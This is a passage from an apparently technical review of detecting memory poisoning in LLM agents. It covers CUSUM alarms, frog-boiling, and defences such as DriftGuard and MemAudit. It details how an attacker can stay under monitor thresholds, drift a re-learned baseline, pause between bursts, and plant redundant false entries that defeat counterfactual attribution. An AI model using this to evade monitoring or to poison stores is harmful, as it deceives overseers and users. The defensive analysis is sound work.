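z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

The average starts at μ, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old observations lose weight. An alarm goes off when z_t is more than Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)) from μ, where the operator chooses L. The square-root factor makes the limit narrower because an average varies less than a single observation. With λ = 0.25 and L = 2.90, the limit is 1.10σ, or 4.4 contradictions above or below 16.

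The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over the baseline:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

The sum S_t starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it reaches h. Subtracting the allowance k each day keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations, or 2 and 20 entries for the company. A day with 22 contradictions adds 22 − 16 − 2 = 4 to the sum, and an average day, with 16, lowers it by 2, though never below zero.

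This formula responds only to increases. A two-sided CUSUM runs a second sum for decreases alongside it.

### How long a small increase takes to find

An alarm that watches a continuing process will go off sooner or later even if nothing is wrong. Its quality therefore depends on two averages. The average time between false alarms is the expected number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed, and the average detection delay is the expected number after a change. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a post by a maker of statistics software, compares a 3σ limit on each observation with a two-sided CUSUM at k = 0.5 and h = 5:

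| Lasting increase, in σ | The same in contradictions per day | Average wait for an alarm, 3σ limit | Average wait for an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 4 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The first row gives the time between false alarms, and the others give detection delays. CUSUM finds small increases much sooner, even though it raises fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for very large increases.

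An increase of 1σ raises the sum by 0.5σ a day on average, so it takes about ten days to reach 5σ. An increase of 0.25σ is smaller than k, so the sum tends to fall by 0.25σ a day. Without an attack it tends to fall faster, by 0.5σ a day, so a chance run of busy days is more likely to push it to the threshold during the attack. A constant small increase can therefore still be detected, but the average wait for an alarm is 139 days, compared with 465 days when there is no attack.

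An alarm is weak evidence of an attack, though. If alarms occur every 139 days under attack and every 465 days otherwise, an attack makes them only about 3.3 times as frequent, so most alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

The company might monitor only increases, since a fall in contradictions is no cause for concern here. This one-sided version goes 931 observations between false alarms, according to tables published by SAS, another maker of statistics software. It takes 142 observations to detect an increase of 0.25σ, almost the same as the two-sided version.

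The operator can also tune CUSUM to slower attacks. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best k for detecting a given shift is half that shift, because no other chart with the same time between false alarms then finds it sooner on average. The usual k = 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of 1σ. In SAS's tables, a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 finds an increase of 0.25σ in 84 observations, instead of 139 with k = 0.5. But it takes 11.4 observations instead of 10.4 to find an increase of 1σ, and false alarms come every 368 observations instead of every 465.

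These figures assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation and that the shift is present from the start, as the software company SigmaXL notes about its own calculations. The first assumption matters a good deal for a new store. If the operator estimates μ from 30 days of data, the typical error is σ/√30, or 0.18σ. CUSUM cannot distinguish an error in the baseline from a real shift of the same size, and the table shows how much a shift of 0.25σ changes the waiting time. Reducing the typical error to 0.05σ would take 400 days of data. The figures also assume independent observations, but real counts may vary with the working week or end-of-month invoices.

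Even a perfectly calibrated CUSUM is too slow to catch a small attack. The attacker in the company example needs about four false contacts to fill most of the top five results, which takes four days at one contact a day. If the sum starts at zero, the chance that it reaches 5σ in that time is well below 1%.

### An attacker who controls the monitored value

The delays in the table apply to an attacker who adds a constant amount to the monitored value but doesn't control its random variation. An attacker who can set the value directly can hold it just under the alarm threshold indefinitely. Control engineers worked on this problem because an attacker who takes over a sensor, such as one in a water plant, can make it report any level.

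Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a way to compare alarms against an attacker who knows the alarm and stays below its threshold. Every alarm has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so the rate can't be used to compare them. They meas 	ured the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and plotted it against the expected time between false alarms. A good alarm keeps this deviation small without raising false alarms too often. They found that many published detection schemes did not limit hidden attacks, and that alarms which accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, generally limited them better than alarms which judge each reading separately.

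For the company, an attacker facing a 3σ limit can keep the count 3σ above the baseline every day. Under the weighted average, they can take a larger first step and then hold the count 1.10σ above the baseline. Under CUSUM, the total excess over T days must stay below h + kT, so the attacker can add k a day in the long run, plus h once. The next table gives these ceilings in false entries.

| Monitor of contradictions | Days between false alarms | False entries per day, long run | Total in 100 days |
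|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ limit on each day | 370 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.25, L = 2.90 | 373 | 4.4 | 452 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 2 | 220 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 368 | 1 | 132 |

CUSUM reduces the hidden attacker's long-run rate to a sixth of what the simple limit allows, or a twelfth with the smaller k. The setting with the smaller k also has a larger h, which permits a bigger burst at the beginning. It allows almost 33 false entries on the first day, compared with 22 for the other CUSUM setting, and allows fewer in total only after 12 days.

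A real attacker would struggle to reach these upper limits. An attacker who hijacks a sensor controls everything it reports, but one who plants entries in a shared store only adds to the honest ones. If the attacker brings the sum to just under 20 and the staff then have a busy day, their extra entries set off the alarm. An outsider who only sends emails would not know the day's count and would have to leave a wide margin.

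But an attacker needs only a small fraction of the ceiling to plant the false supplier contact. All four monitors let through more than four false entries on the first day. A store-wide alarm can limit a campaign that plants false contacts for hundreds of suppliers, but it can't distinguish an attack on one supplier from ordinary contradictions.

A narrower monitor that counts only new entries changing one supplier's contact details could find it. For most suppliers this count is zero in almost every week, so the second or third change in a month would stand out. There are versions of CUSUM for such rare events. However, the company would need a separate monitor for each supplier. If it has 500 suppliers and each monitor raises a false alarm every 465 weeks, the staff get about one false alarm a week. That seems manageable, but the company has to choose in advance what to monitor, and would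 need many more monitors to cover bank details, delivery addresses and prices as well.

### When the baseline follows the data

The baseline has been fixed so far, but few operators can keep it fixed for long, because honest entries change too. If the company takes on a new product line and the number of contradictions rises permanently by 1σ, CUSUM will raise an alarm about every ten days until someone changes the baseline. Operators may want the system to update the baseline itself by recalculating the normal range from recent data.

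Suppose the store records the largest invoice that the assistant may approve without asking anyone, currently €1,000, and a check rejects any new value that differs by more than 10% from the stored one. An attacker can raise the limit to €1,100, then to €1,210, and so on, and the check will accept each change because none exceeds 10%. The limit reaches about €2,140 after eight changes and more than €10,800 after 25. If the check compared every new value with the original €1,000, the attacker could never get beyond €1,100.

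(The supplier's address cannot change in this way, because it is either right or wrong. An attacker can still use gradual poisoning to get a store accustomed to more contradictions or to unfamiliar wording before planting it.)

A re-learned baseline undermines CUSUM in the same way. Let b be the baseline, and suppose the system moves it a thirtieth of the way towards each new observation:

b_t = b_(t−1) + (x_t − b_(t−1))/30

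The attacker keeps the daily count at b + k, so the sum never grows. The baseline rises by k/30 a day, which is 0.0167σ for k = 0.5. After a year it has risen by 6.1σ, from 16 contradictions a day to about 40, without an alarm. With a 3σ limit instead of CUSUM, the baseline could rise by 36.5σ in the same time. The ceilings in the previous table no longer hold because they limit the distance from the baseline, which the attacker is now moving.

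Updating the baseline more slowly slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. If the baseline moved by 1/300 of the difference each day, the attacker would need ten years instead of one, but the company would get alarms for months after each honest change. An operator can avoid this tradeoff by having a person approve every baseline change, or by also keeping an old snapshot for comparison.

### Frog-boiling and ANTIDOTE

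This kind of attack is called frog-boiling, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) introduced the name in a study of network coordinate systems. These systems assign each computer in a network a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between the two computers. Each computer regularly requests other computers' positions, measures the message delays to them, and adjusts its own position to fit.

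A malicious computer can lie about its position. Earlier researchers had shown that crude lies did a lot of damage and had added outlier filters, which discard reports that differ too much from what the receiving computer has recently seen. Chan-Tin and colleagues tested lies small enough to pass these filters. Each lie shifted the victim's position a little, and the recent history used by the filter shifted with it, so the next lie could go further. In their experiments, this disrupted the network more than the earlier attacks, and they concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such systems.

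*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes the same weakness in alarms for internet traffic. The alarm uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which measurements vary most. The alarm treats variation along these directions as normal and goes off when too much of the traffic lies outside them. An attacker who plans to flood a route first sends extra traffic of varying volume along it. The analysis then includes that route among the normal directions, so the later flood no longer looks unusual.

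An attacker who wants quick results can add all the extra traffic within one training period. If the operator retrains the alarm every week, a more patient attacker can add a little more traffic each week than the week before. Rubinstein and colleagues showed that moderate amounts of added traffic could greatly increase the chance of evading detection.

Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the alarm learns what is normal. Ordinary principal component analysis measures spread by variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE instead looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, the robust measure that CoordGuard uses for pairs of passages, and it also sets the alert threshold with robust estimates. The poisoned traffic affected this version much less.

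Such robust estimates are reliable only while the attacker supplies a minority of the data. ANTIDOTE's approach should work in a knowledge store for subjects on which honest staff write most of the entries. It would do little for the bearings supplier's contact, where four false entries already outnumber the single correct one.

### How far a centroid can move

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much honest data is needed. Their detector keeps a centre c and accepts a new item only if it lies within distance r of the centre. Every accepted item pulls the centre slightly towards itself. For a knowledge store, the items could be the embeddings of entries on one subject.

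Suppose first that the attacker supplies every item. The best move is to place each one right at the boundary, in the direction in which they want to push the centre. If new items always have weight 1/n, the centre moves by r/n each time, so after i items it has moved

i × r/n

and there is no limit to how far it can go. If the detector instead gives all past items equal weight, new ones count for less and less. Starting from n honest items, the total is then about

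r × ln(1 + i/n)

With n = 50, moving the centre by five times the radius takes 250 items in the first case and about 7,400 in the second. A long memory forces the attacker to add many more items, but it also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes.

The result is quite different when the attacker supplies only a share ν of the items. Attack items push the centre out by r/n each, while honest items, which scatter around the original centre, pull it back by an average of D/n once it has moved a distance D. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

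D = r × ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the items can move the centre by about 0.05r, however long they continue. A share of 20% moves it by 0.25r, and a third moves it by 0.5r. At one half, the centre moves by the whole radius, and many honest items begin to fall outside the boundary. The formula assumes that the detector accepts all the honest items, so beyond this point the attacker moves the centre further than the formula predicts.

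Kloft and Laskov suggest using those rejections as a safeguard. If the detector rejects too many honest items, the operator can stop it from learning and investigate. They proved that limiting honest rejections also caps the attacker's gain, and their experiments with recorded web traffic and real exploits agreed closely with the bounds. The safeguard requires someone to determine which rejected items were honest.

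The share ν must count only the items that move this particular centre. An attacker who supplies one in a thousand of the company's entries may still supply all of this year's entries about the bearings supplier's contact. If the detector keeps a separate centre for that subject, no honest entries pull it back, and the formula for full control applies. If the detector uses a single centre for the whole store, the attacker can hardly move it, but the boundary has to be wide enough to accept every subject the company deals with, so a false contact passes without the centre moving.

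### What is known about language-model agents

None of the agent studies cited here tested a CUSUM alarm on a real agent memory against an adaptive attacker. The case for using such an alarm rests on the older results and a few experiments that each cover part of the problem.

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The Regina researcher describes four types of attack in an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished. Two of them, one that changes the agent slowly and one that waits for a trigger, could evade evaluations of individual steps and became apparent only in later interactions. This supports monitoring whole sequences, but the article gives no detection or false alarm rates, so it provides no basis for choosing one monitor over another.

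The two researchers also found that an agent could look more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before the attack succeeded. CUSUM is poor at detecting attacks that pause because the sum falls by k on every average day. In the company, an attacker could plant ten false entries on one day and none on the next four. On otherwise average days, the sum would rise by 8 and then return to zero. The attacker would average two false entries a day, as many as the long-run ceiling allows, without the sum ever coming near 20.

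CUSUM has worked reasonably well on single conversations. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to detect jailbreaks in which a user leads a model step by step to produce content it would normally refuse. A small trained network scores each turn's risk from the model's internal state, and CUSUM accumulates the scores. When the sum is high but below the threshold, the system simulates how the conversation might continue with a malicious user and with a harmless one, and raises an early alarm if the two outcomes differ enough.

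On three collections of conversations, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the attack succeeded, with false alarm rates of 6.6–8.0%. Five detectors that evaluate each turn separately were late on average in every test and had false alarm rates of 11.5–23.8%. The comparison favours accumulating evidence, but when Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the early warnings came mainly from the simulated continuations, while CUSUM mainly reduced false alarms.

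Attacks on a knowledge store are also harder to detect than the attacks in SafeDream's test conversations. SafeDream learnt its risk score from labelled attacks, which the company does not have. It also had no need to update its baseline during a conversation, because each one lasts only a few turns. The attackers were not trying to evade SafeDream, since the conversations came from collections published in 2025, before it existed.

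Chang (2026), in *Trivium*, put CUSUM inside an agent that keeps a lasting record of what causes what in its surroundings. The study had no attacker, and the alarm was meant to detect changes in the surroundings and make the agent reconsider settled conclusions. The agent recovered quickly from such changes, but by switching off individual parts, Chang found that the recovery came from continual updating and not from the CUSUM alarm.

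In another of Chang's tests, the variability of the outcomes changed. A detector based on squared errors could detect this, while a signal based on the average error stayed at its usual level. The company's count of contradictions can also miss a false entry. If the assistant deletes the correct contact before it stores the false one, the false entry has nothing left to contradict.

The detector in *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another recent defence, examines the entries retrieved for one action and estimates which of them would divert the agent. Despite its name, it does not compare the store with an earlier state.

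There is better evidence that attackers can exploit a defence that learns from what it observes. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes its own security rules after an agent is harmed. The attacker does not need access to the stored rules. Instead, the attacker causes a real harmful incident, and the defence infers the wrong rule from it, which then keeps disrupting legitimate work. The rule still blocks the original attack, so a test that only repeated that attack would not reveal the problem. The defence becomes too strict, rather than too lenient as in frog-boiling, but both attacks work through the normal learning process.

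Gradual change may not require repeated poisoning. Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning to future work, but in a store that rewrites its own entries, as A-MEM does, one false entry might be enough. Contradictions could keep increasing long after the attacker's last email, and a re-learned baseline could keep adjusting to them.

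## Can poisoning be caught by its effects when the entries look harmless?

A false contact for the bearings supplier contradicts the correct one, so a check on new entries could detect it. Other poisoned entries contradict nothing and can pass any filter that reads them one at a time. To detect these, a defender can examine what the assistant does after retrieving them.

### Fragments and dormant entries

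An attacker can spread a harmful message over several entries. Each one is plausible, and some may be true, but an assistant that retrieves them together draws the attacker's conclusion. Pan and colleagues, who developed DriftGuard, cite an August 2026 paper on one such attack, MemCollusion, against the agent OpenClaw. They describe it as assembling innocuous fragments into harmful coalitions. A single dormant entry can also do harm, but only once a later condition is met. For example, an entry about year-end invoices has no effect until someone asks about one.

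Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, measured how well common defences stop both kinds. Their benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked test cases covering directly harmful single entries, sets of fragments and dormant entries. They ran it on ten models with three kinds of memory. The table gives the share of poisoned cases in which the response matched the attacker's target.

| Defence | Single entry | Fragments | Dormant entry |
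|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| LLM judge before storage | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Weighting by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check blocks 89% of otherwise successful attacks that use single entries, but only 56% of those that use fragments and 64% of those that use dormant entries. Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before storage have a structural limitation. Harm that depends on other entries or on a later condition does not exist yet when the check runs.

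The figures support this better for fragments than for dormant entries. The LLM judge stopped 75% of the successes with dormant entries, about the same share as with single entries (73%). A dormant entry may state both its condition and the action it calls for, so a careful reader can object to it immediately.

A set of fragments offers no such opportunity, but it fails if a filter rejects any fragment it depends on. If every set had three essential fragments and the filter judged each one independently, rejecting only 24% of fragments would stop 56% of the sets. The individual fragments may therefore be even harder to recognise than the table suggests.

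Fragments also have to reach the context together. Under the defences that act before storage, 38.6% of the fragment sets entered the store but the system never retrieved all of their parts. When it retrieved every part, the fragments caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases. Weighting sources by reliability hardly affects single entries but cuts the success of fragments by two-thirds, because it only has to push one fragment out of the results to stop the attack.

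### Running a task with and without one entry

A counterfactual test measures what an entry does instead of how it looks. The operator takes a completed task, removes one of the retrieved entries, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the task again. Let h be 1 if an outcome is harmful and 0 if it is not. The effect of entry m is then

effect(m) = h(outcome with m) − h(outcome without m)

Suppose the company's assistant has sent an invoice query to the false address. When the operator removes the false contact and reruns the task, the assistant finds the correct contact and writes to the supplier, so the false contact has an effect of 1. Removing an entry about the canteen changes nothing, so that entry has an effect of 0. Because a model can give different outputs for the same input, the operator should repeat each run several times.

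Gao and colleagues used such tests to diagnose successful attacks. In the single-entry cases, removing the poisoned entry made 95.7% of the harmful responses clean. The figure was 88.9% for fragments, which they removed together, and 92.2% for dormant entries. They knew in advance which entries were poisoned, so these results confirm the cause of the harm but don't show that an operator could have found those entries.

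The measured effect of dormant entries depends on when they are tested. When their trigger condition held, removing them reduced the match with the attacker's answer by an average of 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary contexts the reduction was about 0.172, so a test that used only ordinary tasks would have missed more than half of the effect.

An operator who only watches the agent is in a weaker position. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) derives a limit on this kind of passive attribution, and shows that the responsible entry can remain hard to identify even after the operator has detected an attack. The argument uses a standard result in statistics. Suppose two entries are equally likely culprits, and TV is the total variation distance between the observations that each would produce. This distance is 0 if the observations would have identical distributions and 1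 if they would never overlap. The best possible guess is wrong with probability

(1 − TV)/2

so if both entries would lead to the same behaviour, the operator might as well toss a coin. Removing one of them can break the tie.

The test still doesn't measure whether an entry is true. Removing the correct contact for another supplier also changes the assistant's action, because that entry was useful. A person or another system has to decide which outcome was harmful, and that is most of the difficulty in catching a false supplier address.

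### How DriftGuard predicts the result of a replay

With five retrieved entries, the test requires at least five extra runs of the task, which is too slow for an assistant that has to answer immediately. Pan and colleagues therefore do the replays in advance and train a model to predict their results.

Before each action, the system saves the state of the agent and its tools, then runs pairs of replays that continue the task from that point. In each pair, one replay uses the retrieved entries unchanged. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol has rewritten one entry to remove suspected harmful content while keeping harmless facts. The agent retrieves four entries at a time, and the system runs three pairs for each entry, so every action requires 12 altered replays.

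For each pair, the system records four effects of the rewriting as yes or no:

- The agent's next action changes, for example in its choice of tool, recipient or order of steps.
- An attack that succeeded with the original entry fails.
- A violation of the rules no longer occurs.
- A legitimate task that failed with the original entry succeeds.

A majority of the three pairs decides each answer. Pan and colleagues then train a version of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the probability of each effect. Its input includes the task, the history so far, the entry in question and the other retrieved entries, but not the agent's planned action or anything that happens afterwards, since none of that would be available in time.

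In use, DriftGuard takes the highest of the four probabilities as the entry's anomaly score. If the score reaches the threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the entry before the agent acts. Pan and colleagues set the threshold on separate labelled data, choosing the value that best balanced the detection rate against the share of alerts that were real. The thresholds ranged from 0.033 to 0.093, so even a probability of a few percent can trigger a rewrite.

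The next table shows results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful entry scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Both detection rates were measured at a false alarm rate of 10%. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models Pan and colleagues tried, ranked the same entries after seeing a few examples.

| Attack data | Harmful share of entries | AUC, DriftGuard | Detection, DriftGuard | Detection, Claude Opus 5 |
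|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 66.8% | 53.2% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55.2% | 39.8% |

DriftGuard's predictions depend heavily on the history. On AgentPoison, the share of alerts that were real, averaged over different detection rates, fell from 0.61 to 0.47 without the history and to 0.39 when the history was scrambled. Evidently, the same entry can be harmless at one point in a task and harmful at another, which a filter before storage cannot take into account.

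As a live defence, DriftGuard reduced attack success to between 3.3% and 6.2% across three attacks and three sets of tasks. A-MemGuard, the consensus defence, left it at 7.0–13.7%. DriftGuard's largest improvement was against sleeper memories (dormant entries) on the Mem2ActBench benchmark, where attack success fell from 77.4% to 3.3% and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 11.5% to 56.1%.

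DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens to each task, compared with 6.19 seconds and 2,603 tokens for A-MemGuard. Rewriting entries took about 80% of the time. Direct replays took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

These results provide little evidence about detecting a plain false contact, such as a wrong address. GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to remove suspicious instructions and associations but keep harmless facts, and a wrong address looks like a harmless fact. If it left the address in place, the two continuations would not differ. Pan and colleagues also discarded pairs in which the rewriting had not removed the suspected mechanism, so their training data probably contain few false claims of this kind. Even a correct alert would not help if the rewritten entry still contained the address.

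### When removing one entry changes nothing

Suppose the company's assistant retrieves two false contacts for the bearings supplier, and either is enough to make it use the false address. If the operator removes only one, the assistant still uses the false address because of the other. Each entry therefore has an effect of 0, and both pass the test. The operator can find the cause only by removing both together.

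Fragments behave in the opposite way. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it, so both have an effect of 1. One-at-a-time removal is therefore well suited to fragments, which are hard to recognise before storage, but it can miss the simplest form of coordination, in which several entries repeat one claim. (It may also implicate an honest entry, if the attacker's fragments rely on it.)

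Gao and colleagues use a formula for pairs that combines these measurements:

interaction(A, B) = effect(A) + effect(B) − effect(A and B together)

This is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for two fragments that are both necessary, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for two false contacts that are each sufficient. Gao and colleagues treat positive values as the sign of a compositional attack and report an average of 0.176 for fragments. An operator who looks only for positive values will miss redundant entries, even after running every test the formula requires.

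An operator could also reverse the test and run the task with only one of the suspect entries at a time. Each false contact would then produce the false address by itself. But some groups escape both tests, as three entries are enough to show:

| How many of the three entries the attack needs | Remove one entry | Keep only one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | Harm continues, cause hidden | Harm occurs, cause found |
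| Any two | Harm continues, cause hidden | No harm, cause hidden |
| All three | Harm stops, cause found | No harm, cause hidden |

Testing every combination would settle the matter, but the number grows quickly. There are 31 ways to remove one or more of five retrieved entries, 1,023 for ten entries and more than a million for 20.

DriftGuard does not solve this problem, because each of its replays changes only one entry. In a redundant group, every entry could be labelled "harmless", and the model would learn to predict that label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture interactions among entries. One of their attacks placed three poisoned entries in each task, and DriftGuard reduced the attack's success rate on Mem2ActBench from 46.7% to 5.3%. But those entries contained explicit hijacking instructions, which the model could presumably detect in each entry separately.

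### Tracing the cause after the damage

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, apply the counterfactual test after an operator has noticed harm. For each harmful outcome, their method removes the retrieved entries one at a time, replays the task and records how much the harm decreases. It adds a second score for inconsistency, in which an entry receives points for every similar entry that contradicts it:

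inconsistency(m) = sum over similar entries of (degree of contradiction × similarity)

MemAudit weights the counterfactual score at 0.6 and the inconsistency score at 0.4, then removes the entries with the highest totals. Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA attacks against a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 70% to 0% for question answering and from 83.3% to 0% for shopping. The counterfactual score alone only reduced success to 32% and 48.3%, and the inconsistency score alone only reduced it to 46% and 47.2%.

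The perfect results are fragile. For GPT-4o's questions, attack success after the audit was 34% with a counterfactual weight of 0.4, 0% with 0.6 and 29% with 0.8. Tan and colleagues do not describe separate data for choosing the weight, so the zero may partly reflect a good choice for these particular tests. (Their tables also disagree about DeepSeek at a poison fraction of 20%, giving its remaining attack success as 10% in one place and 0% in another.)

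The method also started with a definition of harm that most operators would not have. In shopping tasks, an outcome counted as harmful if the agent bought the attacker's chosen product. In question-answering tasks, it counted as harmful if the answer contained one of the labels the attack introduced. For the company, the equivalent would be already knowing that the supplier's address was false.

MemAudit stopped working when poison became common. For questions with GPT-4o, attack success after the audit was 0% at a poison fraction of 20%, 60% at 25% and 90% at 50%. For shopping, it rose from 0% at a fraction of 15% to 86.7% at 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that at higher fractions the poisoned entries support one another, so removing one has little effect and they no longer look inconsistent with their surroundings.

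A store with less than 20% poison may still be unsafe, because redundancy depends on the poison's share of the retrieved entries, not its share of the whole store. The inconsistency score could make matters worse. Suppose four false contacts each fully contradict the correct one, with a similarity of 0.95. Each false contact scores 0.95, but the correct contact scores 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. If the false contacts are redundant, their counterfactual scores are 0, so MemAudit would remove the correct contact first.

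An operator may also look for the cause in the wrong place. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, added a single document to the shared store of three agents that write business reports. The document resembled an ordinary compliance policy, but it led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibited. On the main model tested, the document raised the share of prohibited outputs by an average of 69 percentage points.

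Two of the four safety classifiers, including one trained to recognise memory poisoning, never raised an alarm. The abstract states that none of the four did, but the detailed results show that the other two flagged some documents or finished reports. Ahad and colleagues then took 64 confirmed cases and applied an existing method for finding the cause of agent failures, which attributed every failure to the model. An operator who acted on these results would retrain the model and leave the poisoned document in the store.

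The study's own method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, had a detection rate of 87.5% for identifying the responsible entry and raised no false alarms in an evaluation with 25 scenarios. Even if all 25 had tested for false alarms, seeing none would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 11%. The attacker in this study uploads only one document, so the detection rate provides no evidence about groups of redundant entries.

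### A suspicious sequence of actions

Replays would be unnecessary if attacks left a recognisable trace in the agent's log. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied one possible trace, a memory read followed by an outgoing message such as an email. A successful attack must include this sequence if the agent can learn the attacker's address only from memory and has to call a logged tool to read its memory. Leong found the sequence in all 289 successful attacks examined under these conditions.

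Many systems don't meet the conditions because the surrounding software places memories in the model's context without a tool call. In a version of MINJA on GPT-4.1, the sequence appeared in all 80 successful attacks when the agent read its memory through a tool, and in none of 141 when the software supplied the memories automatically. Leong treats this comparison as only indicative because the attacks came from a few distinct configurations. An operator can make these retrievals visible by having the software log them.

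A classifier based on the sequence and related features separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99. All the sessions were poisoned, so it had not learnt to separate attacks from normal work. It also learnt little that generalised. The data contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table of those combinations did just as well. On combinations missing from the table, the classifier was no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

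Leong then tested the sequence on 4,160 harmless sessions across 13 models. The false alarm rate ranged from 24.7% to 57.6%, depending on the model. The alarm went off every time an agent looked something up in memory and then sent a legitimate message. In the manufacturing company, it would go off whenever the assistant looked up a supplier's correct contact and wrote to it.

An earlier version of the paper recommended the sequence as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. But the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. Leong withdrew the recommendation and described the detector's use on its own as falsified. Both this kind of attack and ordinary work require the sequence.

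### Accuracy on a test set and false alarms in use

An AUC depends on which harmless cases the test includes. Leong's 0.99 came from a comparison with failed attacks, while a deployed alarm would mostly process ordinary emails. The 13-model test used the more relevant comparison, and an alarm with its false alarm rates would be of little use. Leong calculates that if 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be real.

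DriftGuard's test included harmless entries from ordinary steps in a task, but harmful entries were far more common than they would be in most stores. On MPBench, 4.1% of the retrieved entries were harmful. With a detection rate of 55.2% and a false alarm rate of 10%, about 19% of the alerts are real. If only one retrieved entry in 1,000 were harmful, the detector's AUC would be the same, but only about 0.55% of its alerts, or one in 180, would be real.

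DriftGuard's false alarms can make the agent less useful. When Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote nearly every entry, the agents' success on legitimate tasks collapsed. Even a moderate false alarm rate can affect many retrievals, because an agent retrieves several entries at a time. If it retrieves four harmless entries and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, DriftGuard would rewrite at least one of them about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

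## What can no detector do against an attacker who knows it?

A better score might avoid some of the misses and false alarms described so far for particular detectors. Others would remain with any score, because an attacker who knows what a detector examines can submit entries that honest people might also have submitted.

### Two worlds with the same entries

If the bearings supplier changes its accounts contact and three employees each tell the assistant, the store receives three entries. It would receive the same three entries if the contact had not changed and three colluding employees told the assistant the same thing, in the same words and at the same times.

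If a detector examines only the entries, it raises an alarm with the same probability a in both worlds. Its false alarm rate is a and its miss rate is 1 − a, so the two always add up to 1. By this measure, a detector that always raises an alarm, one that never does and one that decides by coin toss are equally good. A larger model or more calibration data would not lower this sum.

The operator can still consider how common each world is. If suppliers really change their contacts 20 times for every attack of this kind, about 95% of such groups of entries are honest. Accepting all of them produces the fewest errors but lets in every attack. To do better, the operator needs evidence that differs between the two worlds, such as the supplier's answer when called on a number the company already had.

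*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines a related problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers work together without a central server. These networks protect themselves against faulty or hostile computers through redundancy, for example by asking several computers instead of one. But one computer posing as many can make up a large part of the network. Douceur showed that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

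According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks. It requires an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity, but Douceur did not explain how the authority could ensure this.

The company already has such an authority for its own staff, because it issues their 200 accounts. It has none for outsiders, who can create as many email addresses as they like. Even for staff, certification shows only that three accounts belong to three people. If one fraudulent email deceives all three and each passes it on, the store gets three certified entries from one source.

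### How much evidence the entries can contain

Most false entries differ from honest ones in some way, so the two worlds are similar but not identical. Let P₀ be the distribution of what the detector observes in normal operation and P₁ its distribution under attack. Let α be the false alarm rate and β the miss rate. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate is the difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to the same set of observations, the set that triggers the alarm. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest such difference for any set, so every alarm satisfies

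α + β ≥ 1 − TV

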